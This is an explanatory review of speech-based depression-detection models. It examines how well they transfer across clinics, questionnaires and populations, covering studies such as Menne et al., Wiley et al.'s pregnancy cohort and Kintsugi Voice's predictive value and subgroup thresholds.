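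In *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared speech models for depression, Alzheimer's disease and autism on 13 datasets in five languages. Performance held up between corpora with the same task and language and dropped noticeably when these differed. Their results also show why such a drop should be compared with the score of a model trained on the new corpus. They used the same method on every corpus, training a small classifier on top of a fixed speech network. With the network WavLM-Large, macro recall was 100% on CMDC, a Chinese depression corpus, and 58% on DAIC-WOZ, even though each model had been trained on the corpus it was tested on. (The CMDC test set appears to have had only 18 people.) A model that moved from CMDC to DAIC-WOZ and scored 58% would have lost 42 points but matched a model trained on DAIC-WOZ.

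Depression models can sometimes transfer between very different settings. Mitra, Shriberg and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-corpus depression prediction from speech*, trained models on German speech and applied them to American patients hospitalized for suicide risk. The language, speakers, setting and recording conditions all differed. Some of the models still gave scores that correlated with a standard depression rating and with whether the recording was made at admission or discharge. This is a useful early result, but it doesn't show how a hospital would have known in advance which model to choose.

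Context probably matters. To show that it matters most, researchers would have to film the same people both watching a screen and answering an interviewer, use the same camera and diagnoses for both, and compare models trained on each set of recordings.

### From one German clinic to another

A change of clinic can cause problems even when the task and language stay the same. For *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026) recorded 96 people in Aachen and 39 in Oldenburg. At both sites, patients with major depression and healthy volunteers were given similar standardised instructions and spoke into a tablet about a positive and a negative event in their lives. Clinicians made the diagnoses. Some of the team worked at ki:elements, a speech-analysis company whose software computed the features.

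The participants differed more between the two sites than the procedure did. The average age in Aachen was 26, compared with 42 for the controls and 38 for the patients in Oldenburg. Aachen's patients were also more severely depressed, averaging 26 on the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), a self-report questionnaire, compared with 16 in Oldenburg. The two sites also used tablets from different manufacturers.

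An earlier study by the same team reported an AUC of 0.93 within the Aachen cohort. The team then retrained its speech model on Aachen and tested it on Oldenburg, where the AUC was 0.63 (confidence interval 0.52 to 0.75). The model flagged 19 of the 20 patients, but also 13 of the 19 healthy volunteers. Its AUC was equal to its macro recall, which suggests that it gave only two different scores and that changing the threshold would not have helped.

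A model that used only age, sex and years of education reached an AUC of 0.67, slightly higher than the speech model's. Education probably accounted for most of that performance, since the patients at both sites had about two years less of it than the volunteers. When Menne and colleagues removed the effects of age and education from the speech features, the AUC fell to 0.59, with an interval that included chance. With 39 people, the intervals overlap heavily, so the results don't establish which model is best. However, they provide little evidence that the voice added much to basic demographic information.

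Some differences between patients and volunteers reversed from one clinic to the other. One was in shimmer, the tiny variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, which people hear as roughness. In the negative story, patients had more shimmer than volunteers in Aachen (14.7 against 12.7) but less in Oldenburg (14.7 against 16.9). Menne and colleagues attribute this to differences in tablets, rooms and distance to the microphone. Those may have contributed, but a different tablet should have shifted both groups, and the patients' average stayed the same while the volunteers' rose. The same happened with a measure of the voice's overall timbre in the positive story. The Oldenburg volunteers or their recordings differed in some way, and with only 19 volunteers, the difference may come from who happened to sign up.

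Timing features held up best. Across both sites, the patients' negative stories had more and longer pauses than the volunteers' and lasted 81 seconds on average, compared with 31 seconds. Since 71% of the participants came from Aachen, a pooled result like this can largely reflect one clinic. Variation in utterance length, another timing feature, was associated with more severe depression in Aachen but less severe depression in Oldenburg.

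Menne and colleagues see more promise in combining speech with the BDI-II questionnaire. In Oldenburg, a model that used only the BDI-II had an AUC of 0.82 and raised no false alarms, but it found just 55% of the patients. Adding speech gave an AUC of 0.83, a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 84%, which they describe as a more balanced profile. However, the questionnaire model's cut-off was based on Aachen's sicker patients, so it was bound to miss milder cases. Lowering the cut-off would also have found more patients, with some false alarms, and would not have required speech recordings.

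### Calls to a US health insurer

The most favourable result for speech comes from a much larger sample of ordinary conversations. In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,007 phone calls between members of a US health plan and its case managers. During each call, the case manager read out the PHQ-9, and the member's answers served as the label. Annotators marked this part of each call so that the researchers could remove it before the model analysed the rest. The authors work for Highmark Health, which supplied the calls, and Ellipsis Health, which built the model and ran the analysis.

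Ellipsis had already trained the model on its own recordings. It used 1,336 of the calls to refine the model, then predicted scores for the other 671 without seeing the actual scores. On those 671 calls, the AUC for a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more was 0.81, barely below the 0.83 on the calls used for refinement. The sample size puts the true figure between about 0.78 and 0.84. The predicted scores were off by 4.06 points on average, compared with about five points if everyone had been given the average score.

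Because of the blinding, nobody at Ellipsis could adjust the model to fit the hidden scores. But the blind calls were a random third of the same collection, from the same insurer, years and pool of case managers. The test was therefore a good in-domain test, not a test on a second cohort, and it can't show how the model would do at another insurer. Running the original model unchanged on all 2,007 calls would have been an external validation.

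The threshold had no independent test. Karlin and colleagues report 72% sensitivity and specificity at the threshold where the two are equal, which can only be found once the true scores are known, but a clinic has to choose its threshold beforehand. More than half the people in the blind calls scored 10 or more, so a threshold that suits them may not suit a population where depression is rarer.

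The text part of the model also received the case manager's words. A case manager who has just heard a member report severe symptoms is likely to talk about therapy or ask about safety, and that conversation would remain after the questionnaire was removed. The model could then infer the score from the case manager's reaction, a shortcut like the one in DAIC-WOZ. Testing a version given only the members' words would show whether it does.

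Karlin and colleagues report that the model worked consistently across age, sex, type of call and social vulnerability, an index based on the member's zip code. Their table for the blind calls gives an AUC of 0.81 and a sensitivity of 72% in every one of the 11 subgroups, even one with only 51 people. Real subgroup results would vary by chance alone, so the table probably repeats the overall figures. Concordance, however, falls steadily from 0.61 in the least vulnerable areas to 0.44 in the most vulnerable. They note that most of the low values come from small groups, but concordance was also only 0.47 among people aged 40 to 64, the largest age group, with 344 members. The insurer's data did not include race or ethnicity.

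Karlin and colleagues also examined 42 calls in which the model and the questionnaire disagreed by at least two severity categories. Therapists who listened without knowing either score agreed with the model about twice as often as with the questionnaire. The researchers suggest that some members had misreported their symptoms on the questionnaire. That may be true, but the therapists and the model judged the same conversation, so a member who hides her distress on the phone could mislead both.

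### Five clinical variables in nine other samples

Better evidence that a model can transfer comes from outside emotion recognition. In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) started with 76 clinical and social variables from 366 depressed inpatients in Münster, and used no recordings. They kept the five variables that best predicted how severe a person's depression was: overall functioning, extraversion, neuroticism, emotional abuse in childhood and somatization (distress from bodily symptoms). They then tested the five-variable model on nine other samples.

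The correlation between predicted and reported severity averaged 0.60. It ranged from 0.48 in a general-population sample of people who reported having ever been diagnosed with depression to 0.73 in inpatients in routine care. The nine samples also included people with a recent first illness, people with persistent depression, and outpatients in long-term psychotherapy. Two samples came from the hospital that had supplied the training data. The other seven came from elsewhere, and one of them combined ten international recruitment sites.

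The model did this with a lot of data missing. One outpatient clinic had recorded only somatization, and the general-population study had only the two personality scores. Richter and colleagues filled each gap with the median from the training sample. Everyone at the clinic therefore had the same value for four of the five predictors, so the result there is mainly a test of somatization rather than of the full model.

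Predicting severity from these variables is also easier than predicting it from a face or voice. A person who reports many bodily complaints and functions badly will tend to score high on a depression questionnaire for the same reasons, so the inputs partly measure the outcome. The correlation would still be 0.60 if the model rated everyone at a new site 20 points too high, because a constant error doesn't affect it. The threshold problem could therefore arise here too.

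The standardised inputs probably explain some of the success. A question about stomach pain means much the same in Münster and Munich, and recording equipment does not affect the answer. Voice and face models may one day add useful information to such questions, but developers can only show this by testing both on the same new patients. Menne and colleagues made that comparison in Oldenburg, and the questionnaire performed better than the voice model.

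## One voice model, the same pregnant women, two questionnaires

Researchers who test a depression model on a second cohort usually change the questionnaire as well as the patients. For instance, *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) uses DAIC-WOZ and a corpus of Swiss German speakers with multiple sclerosis who filled in the BDI-II.

Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the questionnaire in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*. They recorded pregnant women who had each completed two depression questionnaires, so they could run a voice model once and score its output against both.

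### The cohort and the questionnaires

Wiley and colleagues recruited 390 pregnant women across the United States through Cint, an online survey panel. The women were about 22 weeks pregnant and had no current suicidal thoughts. Each made four recordings in a web browser: a 10-second sound check, a minute of free speech about the pregnancy, a two-minute reading passage and a minute of free speech on another topic.

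In the same session, the women filled in the PHQ-8 and a modified Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale. The PHQ questionnaires follow the diagnostic criteria for depression, which include poor sleep, tiredness and changes in appetite. The Edinburgh scale's developers designed it for new mothers and, according to *Comparing the factor structures and reliabilities of the EPDS and the PHQ-9*, played down physical symptoms that are normal after a birth. Its questions focus more on crying, worry and feeling overwhelmed. Wiley and colleagues left out the question about self-harm because they had no way to refer women at risk to a clinician, so their version has nine items.

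The researchers removed 31 women who had submitted two sessions within half an hour. They also excluded sessions with missing audio and women whose zip code they could not match to a Google dataset that summarises each area's income, health and access to care. That left 316 women for the main analysis.

### How the controls work

Wiley and colleagues trained their own model on 375 acoustic measurements, such as pitch, roughness and pause length. With that many measurements, about 19 would differ between depressed and non-depressed women at the 5% significance level by chance. They therefore chose the 20 best measurements in each of the five rounds of cross-validation using only the women in that round's training set. They also used only those women to scale the measurements and choose a threshold. Each woman contributed only one session, so no woman was in both the training and test sets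 in the same round.

They then checked whether the procedure could produce a good score when the voice measurements had no real relationship to the questionnaire results. In one control, they randomly shuffled the questionnaire results among the women. In another, they replaced the voice measurements with random numbers. A procedure with leakage in its feature selection would have an AUC above 0.5 on such data. Theirs had an AUC of 0.508 with shuffled results and 0.504 with random numbers, compared with 0.505 on the real data.

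The controls only partly support Wiley and colleagues' conclusion that the voice signal was absent and the procedure was not broken. They show that the procedure doesn't produce a false signal, but a program that garbled every recording would also score 0.5 on all three tests. Ruling out such a fault takes a positive control, such as adding a known difference to the recordings and checking that the model detects it. Shuffling the labels also can't expose a shortcut like Ellie's follow-up questions, because it breaks the link between the shortcut and the labels too.

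The last control corrected for the number of tests. Four speech tasks, two questionnaires and two cut-offs (10 and 13) make 16 combinations, and 0.8 of them would be expected to reach the 5% level even if the voice carried no information. Wiley and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and applies a stricter limit to the smaller ones. The best combination had an AUC of 0.569 and a p-value of 0.02. This was not significant after correction, because no other combination had a p-value below 0.05 and the limit for the best one was therefore about 0.003. Repeating the search under slightly different rules changed individual AUCs by up to 0.081, so the best of the 16 results, reported alone, would mostly have reflected luck.

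### The pregnancy-trained model

The preregistered main analysis used the reading passage, the zip-code data and a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more. The AUC was 0.494 (confidence interval 0.431 to 0.560). At the standard threshold, the model flagged 64% of the women who scored 10 or more and 62% of those who didn't. In a clinic where 20% of pregnant women score that high, its positive predictive value would be 20.4%, so an alert would barely change a midwife's estimate of whether a woman would score 10 or more.

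Wiley and colleagues then ran the voice part of the model, unchanged, on DAIC-WOZ and on 219 interviews from E-DAIC, with AUCs of 0.505 and 0.478. The voice part had detected nothing in its own cohort either, so these results don't show whether a voice model that worked for pregnant women would also work for other adults. Wiley and colleagues nevertheless describe them as evidence that voice models are specific to their domain.

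Voice may still be useful around childbirth. *A multimodal feature fusion model integrating voice acoustic features* reports an AUC of 0.864 for predicting Chinese women's depression screening results six weeks later, using only voice data collected before they left hospital. That is an in-domain score, so it may not hold elsewhere, but it is well above chance.

### The open model

The second model in the study, the Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM), had already worked on other people. It comes from Kintsugi, a company that has since closed, and anyone can download it. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (2026), by its developers Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, describes recordings from 34,457 people, 23,743 of them in the training set and the rest in the validation and test sets. The speakers used their own phones and computers to talk about topics such as a favourite holiday or sport,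 and filled in the PHQ-9. On held-out speakers, DAM had an average AUC of 0.788 across cut-offs of 10 and 15.

Wiley and colleagues applied DAM without retraining it. The table gives AUCs for a score of 10 or more on each questionnaire. The interviews use the PHQ-8.

| Model (voice only) | Pregnant women, PHQ-8 | Pregnant women, Edinburgh scale | DAIC-WOZ | E-DAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pregnant women | 0.452 | 0.474 | 0.505 | 0.478 |
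| DAM | 0.510 | 0.645 | 0.706 | 0.708 |

DAM's two interview scores come largely from the same recordings, so neither independently replicates the other. USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, the University of Southern California's guide to the corpus, numbers its 189 sessions from 300 to 492. USC ICT's *E-DAIC Depression Database* gives the same range for the sessions in which a person controlled Ellie. Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues (2019) explain in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* that the E-DAIC test set contains only interviews that Ellie conducted automatically. The other 219 E-DAIC interviews, the same number that Wiley and colleagues used, therefore probably include all 189 from DAIC-WOZ.

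*SIGMA* (2026) notes that the participants in these interviews had answered advertisements and were not selected by diagnosis, although Wiley and colleagues call the interviews "general-psychiatric". The 0.71 is a fair external result for DAM, but it comes from one group of volunteers, not psychiatric patients.

In the pregnant women, DAM's AUC was 0.510 against the PHQ-8 (confidence interval 0.411 to 0.609) and 0.645 against the Edinburgh scale (0.541 to 0.744). Both AUCs come from the same women, recordings and DAM scores, so only the labels differ. To test the difference, the researchers drew 136 women at random from the original 136, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference between the two AUCs. They did this 10,000 times. The difference was 0.135, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.248. This is a better test than checking whether the two AUCs' intervals overlap, because a draw with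 unusually clear or poor recordings affects both AUCs.

The result depends on a small number of women. In the main sample, 55.8% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8 and 73.5% did on the Edinburgh scale. Those figures and the agreement between the questionnaires (a kappa of 0.41) imply that about 23% of the women were positive only on the Edinburgh scale and 5% only on the PHQ-8. If the 136 women were similar, about 38 of them got different labels from the two questionnaires, and those differences account for the whole gap between 0.510 and 0.645.

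### Whether pregnancy symptoms explain the gap

Wiley and colleagues suggest that DAM detects emotional distress, while the PHQ-8 partly measures symptoms of pregnancy when given to pregnant women. A woman who sleeps badly, feels exhausted and has lost her appetite can score up to 9 on those three items without feeling low. In other adults, these symptoms are more closely linked to low mood, so a model trained on PHQ-9 scores could still have learned to recognize distress in speech.

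Other research also suggests that pregnancy can produce symptoms that resemble depression. Kitamura, Usui and colleagues (2023), in *What Are The Core Symptoms of Antenatal Depression?*, gave the PHQ-9 to 382 Japanese women at 10 to 13 weeks. The items that best identified the depressed group were low mood, loss of interest, poor self-esteem and poor concentration. Among the women without depression, fatigue was the highest-scoring item. The paper also cites an interview study of 118 pregnant women, in which more than half of those who met the criteria for major depression no longer did when symptoms they attributed to pregnancy were excluded. *Validation of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) as a screening tool* likewise found that pregnant women reported poor sleep and tiredness more readily than most emotional symptoms.

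But physical symptoms can also be signs of depression in this group. In *Associations between commonly used patient-reported outcome tools in postpartum depression clinical practice*, the PHQ-9 items on sleep and fatigue correlated with a clinician's rating of depression at 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.54 for the Edinburgh item on crying. Those women had already given birth, so the finding may not apply at 22 weeks of pregnancy. *Validation of Chinese Multidimensional Depression Assessment Scale (MDAS) in Inner Mongolia* cites researchers who oppose dropping physical symptoms from questionnaires for pregnant women, because without them the scale would not capture how severe the disturbance is.

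The item-level results from Wiley and colleagues only partly fit their explanation. DAM's score correlated with the Edinburgh items on crying (0.26), sadness (0.21) and feeling overwhelmed (0.20), though only crying survived correction for 17 tests. If DAM detects distress, its score should also correlate with the PHQ-8's emotional items, on feeling down and feeling like a failure, but those correlations were close to zero. The only PHQ-8 item with a noticeable correlation was fatigue (0.11), which they treat as a symptom of pregnancy.

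Something besides physical symptoms may therefore separate the two questionnaires. The published Edinburgh scale covers the past seven days and the PHQ-8 the past two weeks, and a voice recording might reflect the shorter period better. The two also had different response options. The researchers could test their explanation with their existing data by rescoring the PHQ-8 without the physical items, which should raise DAM's AUC if they are right.

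### How much weight the comparison can bear

Wiley and colleagues added this comparison after registering the study, and they say that it needs independent replication. Its p-value of 0.02 is not corrected for other comparisons they might have made, and correcting for just three by the simplest method would raise it to 0.06. They found similar differences with 149 and 115 women, but these groups overlap heavily with the 136 and can't count as replications. The Edinburgh result remained significant after correction across ten tests of DAM, with an adjusted p-value of 0.005. This supports the claim that DAM did better than chance against the Edinburgh scale, but not that it did better against the Edinburgh scale than against the PHQ-8.

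The 136 women were also a selected group. DAM requires at least 30 seconds of speech, and only 149 women had a recording that met this requirement. Menne and colleagues found that depressed patients paused more, so a minimum amount of speech could exclude some of the women it is most important to detect.

The altered questionnaire is a more serious problem. Dropping the self-harm question probably made little difference. *Individual participant data meta-analysis to compare EPDS accuracy to detect major depression* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.998 between the nine-item and ten-item totals in 10,906 women. But the survey also replaced the specific answer options for each question with a single scale, from "Yes, all of the time" to "No, not at all", and the researchers had to rescore the responses. The new version was internally consistent and correlated with the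 PHQ-8 at 0.66, so it measured something similar to the original, but no one has established what a score of 10 on it means.

The cut-off changes the task. A PHQ-8 score of 10 split the women roughly in half, while 10 on the modified scale separated the least distressed quarter from everyone else. A model could do better at one of these tasks than the other even if both labels came from the same questionnaire. One analysis avoids cut-offs by using full scores. Among women with the same PHQ-8 score, DAM's output rose with the Edinburgh score (a correlation of 0.28), but among women with the same Edinburgh score, it fell slightly as the PHQ-8 score rose (−0.18). The cut-off is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the correlations come from the same 136 women, so the same chance variation could have produced both the correlations and the gap.

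The women came from an online panel, which limits what a clinic can infer from the results. More than half the women scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, compared with a pooled estimate of about 21% for depression in pregnancy. Wiley and colleagues note that depressive symptoms are often more common in such panels than in national samples. Excluding women with suicidal thoughts also removed some of the most severe cases.

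No clinician interviewed the women, so the study can't show which questionnaire was right. Wiley and colleagues cite large reviews in which the standard PHQ-9 and the Edinburgh scale each had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 84% or 85% against diagnostic interviews. *Convergent Validity of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* also found that scores on both questionnaires were related to disability in pregnant and postpartum women. Even if the PHQ-8 is a poor target for a voice model in pregnancy, it may still be a good test for depression.

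DAM may not be specific to depression. It gives separate scores for depression and anxiety, but Abramenko and colleagues found that the two correlated at 0.999, while the corresponding questionnaires correlated at 0.846. In practice, DAM produces one score for general distress. The Edinburgh scale includes questions about anxiety and the PHQ-8 does not, which could have helped DAM on the Edinburgh scale. An interview that diagnosed depression and anxiety separately would show whether the women DAM flagged were depressed.

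### The speech task and the domain classifier

DAM's results also varied with what the women were saying. Against the Edinburgh scale, its AUC was 0.653 when they talked about their pregnancy, 0.597 when they talked about something else and 0.544 when they read aloud. The intervals overlap widely, and the researchers did not test the differences.

Wiley and colleagues attribute the order to how closely each task resembles DAM's training data, which they describe as spontaneous speech about personal experience. But the developers had asked people to talk about hobbies, music and sport, which seems closer to the non-pregnancy topic than to the pregnancy one. What the women said may also explain the order. DAM receives only audio, but its developers trained part of it to imitate a text model, so it can pick up some of what people say. When Abramenko and colleagues cloned speakers' voices and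 had the clones all read the same passage from *Frankenstein*, the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.69. When a woman describes a difficult pregnancy, DAM can use her words as well as her tone, which it can't do when everyone reads the same passage.

To measure how much the recordings differed, Wiley and colleagues trained a domain classifier, a model that predicts which dataset a recording came from. It used the same 20 acoustic measurements as their depression model. Its AUC for telling the pregnant women's recordings from those in DAIC-WOZ was 0.89, and 0.88 for E-DAIC, while the depression model performed at chance on the same interviews.

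The two datasets differ in several ways that the classifier could use. One consists of recordings of women using their own devices at home or elsewhere, and the other of men and women in conversation, wearing a headset microphone. Even the depression model's output predicted a speaker's sex (AUC 0.62 to 0.63) better than it predicted depression. The result also partly makes up for the missing positive control, because it shows that the measurements carried information about the recordings.

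A domain classifier could alert a clinic's staff that their recordings are unlike those used in the validation. Staff can't detect a problem from the depression model's output because, as Wiley and colleagues point out, DAM's scores have much the same distribution whether its AUC is 0.71 or 0.51. However, a high score for a domain classifier doesn't prove that a depression model will fail. If two clinics had different microphones, a classifier could tell their recordings apart by background hiss alone, while the pauses that indicate depression stayed intact. The classifier also could not have warned staff about the effect of the questionnaire, because DAM's AUC was 0.510 with one questionnaire and 0.645 with the other on the same recordings.

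### What "validated" has to name

Wiley and colleagues recommend that every validation claim name the population, speech task and questionnaire. For DAM, the claim would be that it identified scores of 10 or more on a modified nine-item Edinburgh scale with an AUC of 0.645, among US online-panel members who were about 22 weeks pregnant and spoke freely or read aloud in a web browser. Shortening this to "validated in pregnancy" would hide the 0.510 result.

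DAM's documentation is much less specific. The model card, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, lists clinical decision support and continuous monitoring among the intended uses. Its stated limitations cover background noise, accents and languages other than English, but not pregnancy or the choice of questionnaire.

An antenatal clinic that already used the PHQ-9 could read that card, install DAM and find that its alerts had no relation to the women's questionnaire scores. The staff would not know whether DAM was detecting distress the questionnaire had missed or was wrong. To find out, they would have to interview a sample of the women, including some whom neither DAM nor the questionnaire had flagged.

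## Kintsugi's voice test for depression: test set, predictive value and subgroups

Kintsugi tested DAM's predecessor, Kintsugi Voice, on 4,456 adults whose recordings had not been used to train it. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, compared the software's output with the adults' PHQ-9 scores. Among those who received a yes-or-no result, the software flagged 71.3% of the people who scored 10 or more and cleared 73.5% of those who scored lower. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held equity in it. A US National Science Foundation grant funded the research.

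### Two parts of one recruitment drive

Between February 2021 and July 2022, Kintsugi advertised for volunteers in the United States and Canada on Reddit, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram. Each volunteer was paid $5 to fill in the PHQ-9 and then answer the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds, using their own phone or computer. Women and young people volunteered most readily, so the company added advertisements showing men and older people. The final sample was still 69% women, and the average age was 37.

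Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 64,058 failed the eligibility checks, which removed incomplete, duplicate and fraudulent surveys. Of the remaining 21,472, another 6,574 (31%) had unusable audio, which left 14,898. Clinics could well have the same problem with audio, though they would see little fraud.

The researchers trained the model on 10,442 people and tested it on the other 4,456. Nobody was in both sets, so the model could not score better by recognising a voice from training. The test was still in-domain, because everyone had responded to the same advertisements, answered the same question and filled in the same questionnaire. The researchers also balanced the two sets for demographics and PHQ-9 scores, which made them more alike than a random split would have.

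Kintsugi's large test set makes its sensitivity estimate fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 69.0% to 73.5%, which is narrow for this field. The interval covers the variation to expect if Kintsugi tested another batch of volunteers from the same recruitment drive. It does not cover the difference between those volunteers and the patients in a doctor's waiting room, and testing more such volunteers would not change that. Similarly, Menne and colleagues could not have foreseen their speech model's poor result in Oldenburg by recording more people in Aachen.

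A doctor may ask something other than "How was your day?", which invites people to talk about their mood. Mazur and colleagues describe the voice signal as purely physiological and independent of what people say. The voice-cloning test by Abramenko and colleagues suggests otherwise for DAM, which did worse when every voice read the same passage. Cloning may have removed some of the vocal signal, so the words may not account for the whole drop. Kintsugi Voice is a different model, but it also used features from a network pre-trained on speech, and those features could carry traces of the words.

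A smaller doubt is whether the researchers used the held-out set to choose the two thresholds, which they set to minimise errors. The paper describes only two sets of people and does not state which one they used. If they used the held-out set, this would have inflated the results, though probably only a little with so many people.

Most of the evidence on voice and mental health comes from similar tests. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, a scoping review of 68 studies, 56 of them on depression, found that 79% used controlled speaking tasks and that much of the evidence came from internal validation.

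### What a positive result means

About 46% of the people who received a yes-or-no result scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, and the positive predictive value was 69.3%. Mazur and colleagues note that the 46% is far above the 8.6% prevalence of major depressive episodes in the United States and that this raises the predictive value, but they don't calculate by how much. The table below shows the results of applying the same sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people at 8.6% prevalence.

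| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the person | 61 | 242 | 303 |
| Software does not flag | 25 | 672 | 697 |
| Total | 86 | 914 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 61/303, or about 20%, so about four in five flagged people would not be depressed, even though the software is as accurate as before.

This calculation assumes that the error rates will be the same in the new population, which may not be true. In a supplement, Mazur and colleagues report that the people falsely flagged had an average PHQ-9 score of 6.1, so many of them had mild symptoms. The general population includes more people with hardly any symptoms, whom the software may be less likely to flag, so the false-alarm rate could be lower there. But depressed people there may be less severely ill than volunteers for a depression study, and milder cases are usually harder to detect.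 Not all the missed cases were mild, however, since half of the people the software missed scored 13 or more.

The calculation also mixes two targets, because the software's error rates were measured against a questionnaire, the PHQ-9, while the 8.6% refers to major depressive episodes. Mazur and colleagues put the PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity at 88%. If the software's errors are unrelated to the questionnaire's, the software would find 57 of the 86 people with a major depressive episode and miss 29. It would also flag 291 people without one, and the predictive value would drop to 16%. Comparing the software directly with clinical interviews would make this conversion unnecessary, and Kintsugi later did so, using the SCID-5, for its application to the US Food and Drug Administration.

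A positive result raises the estimated chance that a person is depressed from 8.6% to 20%, and a negative result lowers it to below 4%. Most positive results are therefore wrong, but they can still be useful if they lead only to a questionnaire. Mazur and colleagues cite estimates that doctors screen fewer than 4% of primary care patients for depression, so the realistic alternative in many clinics is no screening. They argue that missed cases carry little extra risk because the software only supplements existing practice, but this is true only if staff don't skip the questionnaire because of a negative result.

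Doctors could also use the questionnaire more often. In *The Role of Voice Analysis in Early Detection*, a letter replying to the study, Tenajas and Miraut (2025) are hopeful about voice analysis but describe the PHQ-9 as efficient and easy to use in their own work in Spanish primary care. Voice screening is worthwhile only if it saves enough time to justify the cases it misses.

### The people without a yes-or-no result

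Kintsugi Voice gives each recording a score from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5631 produces "Signs of Depression Detected", one below 0.4449 produces "Signs of Depression Not Detected", and one in between produces "Further Evaluation Recommended". The published sensitivity and specificity exclude the 920 of the 4,456 people (about 21%) whose scores fell in between.

According to the model card for the later model, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, people in the middle band count in neither the numerator nor the denominator of sensitivity and specificity, and the user chooses what share of people to leave undecided. Widening the band leaves out more of the hardest cases, so it usually raises both figures without improving the model.

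The effect on Kintsugi Voice depends on how many of the 920 were depressed. The paper does not give the number, but their average PHQ-9 score was 9.7, the same as in the whole held-out set, so it is reasonable to assume that about 46% of them, or 420 people, scored 10 or more. The published figures imply that the software classified 1,613 people scoring 10 or more and flagged about 1,150 of them. If the 420 count as not detected, sensitivity is 1,150/2,033, or 57%.

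| Treatment of the 920 people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 71% | 74% |
| Counted as not flagged | 57% | 79% |
| Counted as flagged | 77% | 58% |

Which row applies depends on what the clinic does with the result. If a receptionist files it and the patient goes home, the relevant sensitivity is 57%. The intended response, however, is for a clinician to screen the patient properly. Suppose a clinic gave the PHQ-9 to everyone whom the software flagged or left undecided, and that 86 of its 1,000 patients would score 10 or more. About 447 patients would fill in the questionnaire, and the clinic would find 66 or 67 of the 86. It would give about 553 fewer questionnaires than if it screened all 1,000 patients, and miss about 20 people.

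An undecided result can be sensible, since the clinician then knows that the software is of little use for this patient. But a buyer needs to know how common such results are. Only about 55% of the otherwise eligible volunteers got a yes or a no, and the rest had undecided results or failed recordings.

### One threshold for women and men

Mazur and colleagues also report results by sex, age and ethnicity, which makes a basic subgroup audit possible. The table gives sensitivity and specificity in percent, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column is the sum of the two, which would be 100 for a test no better than chance and 200 for a perfect test.

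| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.0 (71.4–76.5) | 68.9 (66.2–71.4) | 142.9 |
| Men | 59.3 (54.0–64.4) | 83.9 (80.8–86.7) | 143.2 |
| Under 60 | 71.9 (69.5–74.2) | 71.8 (69.6–73.9) | 143.7 |
| 60 and over | 63.4 (54.3–71.9) | 86.8 (81.6–91.0) | 150.2 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67.4 (60.7–73.7) | 77.5 (72.8–81.8) | 144.9 |
| Black or African American | 72.4 (64.0–79.8) | 75.9 (69.3–81.7) | 148.3 |
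| Hispanic or Latino | 80.3 (72.6–86.6) | 68.6 (60.1–76.3) | 148.9 |
| White | 70.7 (67.7–73.5) | 72.8 (70.0–75.4) | 143.5 |

The software missed 41% of depressed men and 26% of depressed women, but it also raised far fewer false alarms about men, and the two error rates add up to almost the same total for each sex. Men's scores may run lower than women's at the same level of depression, which is a simpler explanation than depression being harder to hear in men's voices. The software might then rank men just as well as women, but the threshold of 0.5631 would be stricter for men, putting the two sexes at different operating points (trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms).

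The signal may not be equally strong in men and women. Given the intervals, the true difference between their sums of sensitivity and specificity could be as much as seven points in either direction. A typical test has its highest sum when sensitivity and specificity are about equal. The men's figures are further from that balance than the women's, so if anything, the software may distinguish depressed from non-depressed people slightly better among men.

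Mazur and colleagues suggest that the model had too few men to learn from (27% of the training set) and needs better training on depression in men. They also cite research suggesting that a model can learn to associate a masculine voice with a lower likelihood of depression. This second explanation fits their results better. The error rates and the supplement's figures on who was misclassified imply that about 37% of the men with a yes-or-no result scored 10 or more, compared with 48% of the women. The model's inputs included speaker embeddings, which are numbers that developers normally use to tell voices apart and that usually reveal a speaker's sex. The model could have learned from them that men in this sample were less often depressed, and given men lower scores as a result.

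Men made up 31.7% of the missed cases but only about 22% of the depressed people in the held-out set. In the supplement, Mazur and colleagues instead compare the 31.7% with men's share of the whole held-out set, 27.9%, which understates the gap because only depressed people can be missed cases.

The software returned undecided results for 20% of men and 21% of women. Counting these as not detected makes the gap between the sexes more serious. If the undecided men and women were depressed as often as the others of their sex, the software found 59% of the depressed women and 47% of the depressed men.

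### Separate thresholds

If men's scores simply run lower, a clinic could use a lower threshold for them. If this gave men the same sensitivity and specificity as women, then at a prevalence of 8.6% the software would find 13 more depressed men per 1,000 men tested and raise 137 more false alarms, about 11 for each extra case. That may be acceptable if the next step is a short questionnaire, but not if it is an appointment with a psychiatrist.

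Equalising the error rates would also make a flag less reliable for men than for women. In the study, 68% of flagged men and 69% of flagged women scored 10 or more, so the single threshold was fair in that sense. If men had the same error rates as women, their figure would fall to 58%. When depression is more common in one group and the test is imperfect, no thresholds can equalise sensitivity, specificity and predictive value at once. A clinic has to decide which kind of equality matters most to its patients.

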